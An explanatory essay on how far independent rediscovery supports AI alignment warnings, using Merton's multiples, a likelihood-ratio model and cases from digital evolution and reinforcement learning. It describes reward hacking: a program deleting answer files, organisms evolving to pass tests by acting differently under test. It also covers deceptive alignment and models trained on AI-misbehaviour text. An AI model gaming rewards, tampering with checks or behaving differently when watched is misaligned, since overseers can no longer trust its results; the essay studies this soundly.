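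In his 1963 article, Merton wrote that multiples, or independent discoveries of the same thing, "confirm the truth of the discovery", but conceded in brackets that people had sometimes reached errors independently too. He argued that multiples happen because scientists who work far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the same forces could lead them all to the same mistake.

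Even a famous case of independent discovery can have a partly shared source. The historian John Hedley Brooke recalls that Alfred Russel Wallace nearly beat Charles Darwin to the theory of natural selection. Both men credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Malthus gave them a premise but not the theory, and each had years of his own observations, so their agreement is still good evidence, though it would be stronger if they had read nothing in common.

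Merton's account suggests a simple model in which many scientists each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is one discoverer per discovery, about 18% of discoveries will have two, 6% will have three, and about one in ten million will have ten.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for discoveries made more than once. They counted papers as versions of one discovery if later authors cited them in place of the same earlier work. The results supported Merton's claim that discoveries come from their historical context more than from individual genius. But the number of versions per discovery had a much longer tail than the Poisson model allows, and they conclude that multiples "are not independent". The method is indirect, since two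 papers can replace the same work in later citations without discovering the same thing. A long tail could also arise because some discoveries are easier than others. Still, the result is a reason to check for independence before assuming it.

### Counting independent findings

The argument from rediscovery has a numerical form. The odds that a problem is real, after several findings, are

odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

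where each L is the *likelihood ratio* of one finding, or how many times more likely the finding is if the problem is real than if it is not.

Suppose someone thinks a problem is equally likely to be real or to be a product of one community's way of thinking. Suppose also that any field that looks into it would report the problem 60% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not. Each report is three times as likely if the problem is real, so three independent reports turn even odds into 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if two of the fields took the idea from the third, they would have repeated it whether or not the problem was real. The three reports then count as one, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

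Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each later field repeated the first. The chance that it reports the problem is then 80% if the problem is real and 60% if it is not, a ratio of 4 to 3. The three reports together give odds of about 5.3 to 1, so a 50% chance of copying removes most of the value of the second and third reports.

Fields that looked for the problem and found nothing also count as evidence. Merton pointed out that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem without success. In this example, a field has a 40% chance of finding nothing if the problem is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, so each field that finds nothing halves the odds that the problem is real. Three reports alone gave odds of 27 to 1. If five other fields looked and found nothing, the odds fall to 27 × (½)⁵,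 or about 0.84 to 1, which is slightly worse than even.

### Results from people with no interest in alignment

The best evidence comes from researchers who were not looking for the problem and did not want to find it. In *digital evolution*, a program makes many copies of a design with random changes, keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*, and repeats the process for many generations. The fitness function does the same job as a reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers in the field for stories about unexpected results, and published 32 of them. Several are clear cases of reward hacking:

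| Researchers' aim | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk (Karl Sims, 1994) | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that did not move |
| Repairing a program that sorts numbers | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
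| Repairing another program | How closely the output matched files of correct answers | A program that deleted the files, which gave it and its rivals perfect scores |
| Braking an aircraft on a carrier (Robert Feldt, 1997) | Low stress on the aircraft and pilot | Forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and sometimes recorded them as zero |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Energy according to a physics model | All the atoms at one point |

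Sims and Feldt did this work before the alignment community began to form, so they cannot have taken the idea from it. The failures also spoiled their experiments. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treated such results as nuisances, fixed the fault and left it out of the published paper. Someone who expects a problem may see it in ambiguous evidence, but a failure such as a deleted file is clear whatever the researcher expected.

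These cases are not fully independent. The researcher who bred jumping creatures was building on Sims's work, and all six experiments used evolutionary search, so the failures might reflect a weakness peculiar to that method. Reinforcement learning provides a separate check. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. The boat-racing program that circled a lagoon made the same kind of error many years later. Lenat's Eurisko, which used neither method, had already produced a rule that falsified its own score.

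### Shared stories and loose concepts

One objection is that many of the warnings draw on the same stories. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie to explain his, and almost everyone who has since warned about machines that follow instructions too literally grew up with similar tales. Lehman and colleagues also compare digital evolution to a genie and cite Campbell's and Goodhart's laws, so their interpretation is not independent of the older warnings, even if the experiments are.

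This objection is stronger against arguments than against experiments. A writer who knows the story of the genie is more likely to imagine a machine that grants wishes too literally. But Sims's creatures would have fallen over no matter what he had read. His reading could only have affected whether he noticed the pattern and what he called it.

People may also agree because they all met the same problem, not because they copied one another. Doctors in one city who report the same unusual symptoms in the same week may all be seeing a real outbreak. Kerr, Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas all published or spoke in 1974–76, when governments were relying heavily on statistics to manage economies and social programmes. This makes their warnings less independent, but part of what they shared was the experience of watching such measures fail.

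Some concepts are also loose enough to fit almost anything. If people would report a problem equally often whether or not it was real, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds that it is real, however many there are. In one of the digital evolution stories, a team asked for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk at every possible level of foot contact. They assumed that walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, but someone who counted every surprise as reward hacking would have included it.

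A harder case comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations. To isolate their effects, he tried to remove every mutation that made an organism reproduce faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

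Ofria's result supports the claim that selection can produce systems that pass a test and behave differently outside it. The organisms that behaved differently under test survived, though they had no aim and no idea that anyone was testing them. This resembles deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aim during training, but it isn't evidence that a system will reason about its overseers and decide to mislead them. A definition that covers both cases would obscure this difference.

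### Which ideas people remember

People also tend to remember the warnings that researchers later rediscovered. A list of rediscovered ideas leaves out those that nobody needed again, and few people keep a record of failed predictions about machines. Such a list therefore cannot show that old warnings are usually right.

The digital evolution collection has a similar bias, because its organizers asked for surprising stories and chose a "greatest hits" set from 90 submissions. The published literature has the opposite bias, since researchers usually left such results out. The collection therefore can't show how often these failures occur. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers intend and what they select for, and they propose a survey to measure how often surprises happen.

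### Models that have read the warnings

Language models raise a new problem of independence, because their training text includes much of what people have written about dangerous AI. A model that deceives its testers may be imitating that text. Alex Turner named this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. In January of that year, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model further on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but the model became more prone to related behaviour.

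Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text. Another read the same text without documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, which removed about 9% of the main training text. Two more read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written synthetic documents about situations similar to some of these scenarios, but none for the others.

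| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% do not show a strong tendency to misbehave. The stories about badly behaved AI had a small effect, limited to scenarios that the documents covered. The effect of the stories about well-behaved AI was much larger and extended to other scenarios. After the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model that had read stories about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary text, and the benefit of the stories about well-behaved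 AI persisted.

Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training from different random starts, and they acknowledge that choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting over a long task. Their results show that training on text about AI can influence a model's choices, but not how much of larger models' misbehaviour comes from it. The model trained on little text about AI still chose the misaligned option in 22–31% of cases.

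Different companies train their models on much of the same web text. If models from three companies all mislead their testers in a way that alignment researchers had predicted, all three may have learned the behaviour from those predictions. The behaviour is equally harmful to anyone who relies on the models, whatever its origin, but it is weaker evidence that capable systems would behave this way without being trained on the predictions.

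The training data of today's coding agents may include accounts of programs that cheat by altering their tests, so older results have a value that newer ones lack. The program that deleted the files of correct answers was produced by random changes and selection, without any such accounts. Its behaviour shows that this kind of tampering can arise without earlier examples to learn from.

### From a type of failure to its severity and remedy

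One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists. Further cases show how widely it occurs. Police forces, evolved programs and reinforcement learning agents have all raised a score without doing what it was supposed to measure, so the cause is probably the gap between the score and the goal, not a defect in any one method.

When separate versions of an idea agree, their agreement supports only the claims they share. Wiener's warning, for example, does not support Bostrom's claim that a machine would have an incentive to stop people from interfering, because Wiener did not make that claim. Similarly, Winner's account of large organizations cannot confirm that an economy might one day run without people, because he assumed that it could not.

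Rediscovery is even weaker evidence of how severe a failure will be in future systems. The failures in the digital evolution collection mostly wasted researchers' time, and the researchers could usually correct them. In the program-repair cases, changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually worked. Ofria needed more attempts. He first varied the test inputs, but the organisms evolved to do only sometimes the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so many still passed the test. He succeeded by comparing each organism's rate of reproduction with its ancestors' and removing the faster ones as they appeared. The physicists who wanted new arrangements of carbon corrected their model once, got a result that broke another physical law, and ended the collaboration. These cases show that corrections can fail, but not whether people could correct a system more capable than themselves.

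Rediscovery also doesn't show that a proposed remedy works, since several people may reach the same remedy because it is obvious. Inventors in many countries have designed wheels that shifting weights were supposed to keep turning forever, and none of them worked. A remedy therefore has to be tested separately. The researcher whose jumping creatures had evolved into motionless towers tried an obvious correction, scoring each creature by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some of the next creatures scored nearly ten times higher, but they were long poles with heavy heads that tipped over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.
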